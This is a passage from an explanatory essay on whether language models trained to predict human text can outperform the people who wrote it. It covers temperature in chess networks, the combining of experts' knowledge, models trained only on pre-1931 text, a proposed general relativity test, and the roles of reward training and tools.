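Neither network surpassed its players without a low temperature, and the team proved that a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting. If every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a perfect predictor that samples at a temperature of 1 does exactly as well as the players' average, so it can't beat the best player. Lowering the temperature helped mainly by preventing occasional blunders. It raised the estimated chance of winning for the network trained on the weakest players by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

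After about fifteen moves, nearly every position is one that nobody in the data had faced, so the networks could not simply choose the move most players had made there. They had to generalise from games that were similar in some useful way. In a plot of a network's internal states, positions that were already won or lost fell into different areas from balanced ones.

The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. Random mistakes may account for most of the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. In common positions, the moves became less varied as the rating cap rose, as we would expect if they are right. But both successful networks stopped at about the same level, so networks of this size may also be unable to play much better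 than 1,500 without a board, whoever they learn from. Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that low temperatures improved language models' answers on a reading comprehension test. Removing noise can therefore help outside chess, but this test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. The team cautions that its results are not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

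### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, moved from chess to factual questions. They made up a world of people and places, and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it, some of which were false. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them about the facts.

In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common, even though it fell short of a majority.

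Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested experts who wrote mainly about their own subjects. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% of the time on the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, each would score 50%. If each of them writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 will score

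0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

Here the model outperforms both of its sources without sampling at a low temperature, because whoever knows a subject better has already written more of the training text about it. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and models trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy. The models were more accurate when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

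This is probably the main reason a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky when hardly anyone could discuss all three. But on any single question, it only needs to repeat what some specialist already knew.

A harder test used questions that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know which company Ada works for and another where that company is based, but neither alone can say where Ada's employer is based. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts, which it learned almost perfectly, and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's field. On two-step questions that crossed fields, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type.

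When the model could write down the intermediate step, its score rose to over 60%. Each step was then one that at least one expert knew. Through prediction, the model had evidently learned most of the facts it needed, but it was bad at combining them in a single step. Preliminary experiments suggested that a larger model would be only slightly better at this.

### Laws behind the data

A record of many planets' movements implicitly contains the law of gravity, even if nobody who compiled it knew the law. The news article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. Rules that each work in a limited set of cases may together predict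 almost as well as the true law, in which case training does little to push a model toward that law.

Models can infer a simple hidden rule in at least some cases. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the line width of a document. It is much harder to test whether models can infer something nobody has discovered, because a modern model's training text includes most of what people have discovered.

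Telling a modern model to forget later discoveries does not work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that later knowledge can still affect the answers, especially when its only link to the question is cause and effect. For example, a model told that the year is 1928 might never mention the coming stock market crash but still advise against buying shares. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text alone.

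### Models that stop in 1930

In April 2026, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest such model its makers knew of. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Across nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, talkie's surprisal was higher for events after 1930, rose most for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Its lower surprisal for the 1930s than for later decades may partly reflect an ability to predict where the world was heading, but events of the 1930s also involve many people, places and phrases already familiar in the 1920s. Without forecasts from the time for comparison, the results can't show whether talkie predicted events better than people of the time could.

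Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program in Python from a few examples. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the function that decodes it. The only change needed was from a plus sign to a minus sign, but making it suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation. Performance on these problems improved slowly with model size.

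Any success is hard to interpret because modern information can leak into the training data. Old documents sometimes have wrong dates or modern introductions, and although the team filtered its collection, talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Failures are also hard to interpret because they may come from poor transcriptions of old pages. In controlled experiments, training on standard machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

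Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on even less text, 54 billion tokens. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check that the model knows what happened before 1913 but not what happened later.

### Deriving general relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

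Attempts to get a model to exceed the people it learned from have mostly failed so far. According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which already contains a key idea of general relativity. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum, but it usually produced plausible-sounding physics of the period without apparent understanding.

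We can learn little from these failures about what a stronger model could do, since Llama 3 trained on up to 58 times as much text as talkie did. The shortage of old text is also a problem for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but there is less from before 1911. A fair test would also need questions that don't hint at the answer, but the people who write them already know it.

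In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which draws conclusions from premises; induction, which generalises from many cases; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He argues that Einstein needed abduction to reach his premises, because he had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce the premises they start from. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly carry out the deductions if it were given Einstein's premises, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of inventing them, whatever its size.

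The history supports Zahavy's claim that general relativity did not come from fitting a large amount of data, but it doesn't show that a language model couldn't arrive at such a theory. Besides observations, the text available in 1911 included papers in which physicists, including Einstein, proposed new explanations of puzzling results. A model that predicts those papers well might learn something about how to propose such explanations, though whether it would learn enough is an open question.

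Some later discoveries would be unfair tests because they depended on facts that no earlier text contained. A commenter under the essay on superior text gave the example of a new species of bacteria, whose properties nobody could have deduced from older papers. Another replied that Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. General relativity suits the test because a sufficiently good thinker could infer it, like the moth, from what people already knew.

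### Knowing more than people would write

Some people accept that prediction can teach a model more than any person knows, but still expect its output to stay at a human level. Suppose a model has learned enough chemistry to be 95% sure that a popular explanation is wrong, but 80% of the people who write about the question accept it. To keep its loss low, the model must give the popular explanation a probability of 0.8, so its answers don't reflect what it has learned about the chemistry. Lowering the temperature would make it give the popular explanation almost every time.

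How much ability stays hidden in this way depends on what the text reports. A model that can predict an experiment's result will write that result, since authors usually report what they measured. Ability stays hidden when the text gives a person's opinions, explanations or decisions, because these depend on what that person knows.

One way to get better text from a model is to prompt it to imitate a better author. Models gave more true answers when a prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, but this works only to the extent that the training text contains good examples of such authors. Another idea is to train a model on science papers up to 2010, each headed by its date and title, and then prompt it for a paper dated 2020. A commenter pointed out that the result might be fiction that someone could have written in 2010. A model trained on general text would be even more likely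 to produce such fiction, because the only texts it had seen with future dates were forecasts and fiction.

A program can draw out more by using a model's predictions for a purpose other than imitation. Imagine a chess position where people play a certain sacrifice 1% of the time and then win 80% of their games, while they win 40% after any other move. A model that imitates them will play the sacrifice 1% of the time. If the prompt states that the player goes on to win, this rises to only 2%. But a program could ask the model how likely a win is after each move and choose the highest figure, and then it would play the sacrifice every time. The knowledge comes from predicting human games, but the program supplies the aim of winning. (The figure for the sacrifice may be unreliable, since the model has seen so few examples of it.)

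### Rewards, tools and time

Reward training builds such an aim into the model itself. The essay on superior text describes a simple way to train a model to multiply four-digit numbers. A program picks two numbers at random, the model writes out a solution step by step, and another program checks every step. The correct solutions become training material. They don't have to resemble human work, because no person has to write them.

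Automatic checking is possible even when the answer isn't already known, contrary to what one commenter thought. It is often much easier to check an answer than to find it, as with a text that has to match a given hash. The model does have to succeed occasionally, though. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a success to learn from, but if it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, there will be nothing to reward.

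Human text can raise the success rate enough for this to work, but it isn't always necessary. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed Stockfish. Their own networks, trained only to predict human games, reached a rating of about 1,500. AlphaZero could also search ahead before each move, so reward doesn't explain the whole difference.

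The same mixture of causes makes the mathematical results of 2026 hard to interpret. In May, for example, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 quotes Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not merely search by brute force. Mullainathan added that, unlike Einstein, it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

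No person had found the answer, so a system that learned from human text can evidently go beyond what people have done. But such results don't show that prediction alone is enough, because developers also rewarded the systems for correct answers, let them compute at length, and gave them tools, such as programs that run calculations or check proofs.

To separate these causes, researchers could give a base model the same tools and proof checker, and a very large number of attempts at the same problem. If it solved the problem even once in a million attempts, it had already learned the necessary ideas from prediction, and reward training had mainly made the model better at finding them. If only the reward-trained model succeeded, that would suggest it had learned something new from reward training, though a million failures by the base model can't rule out a very rare success.
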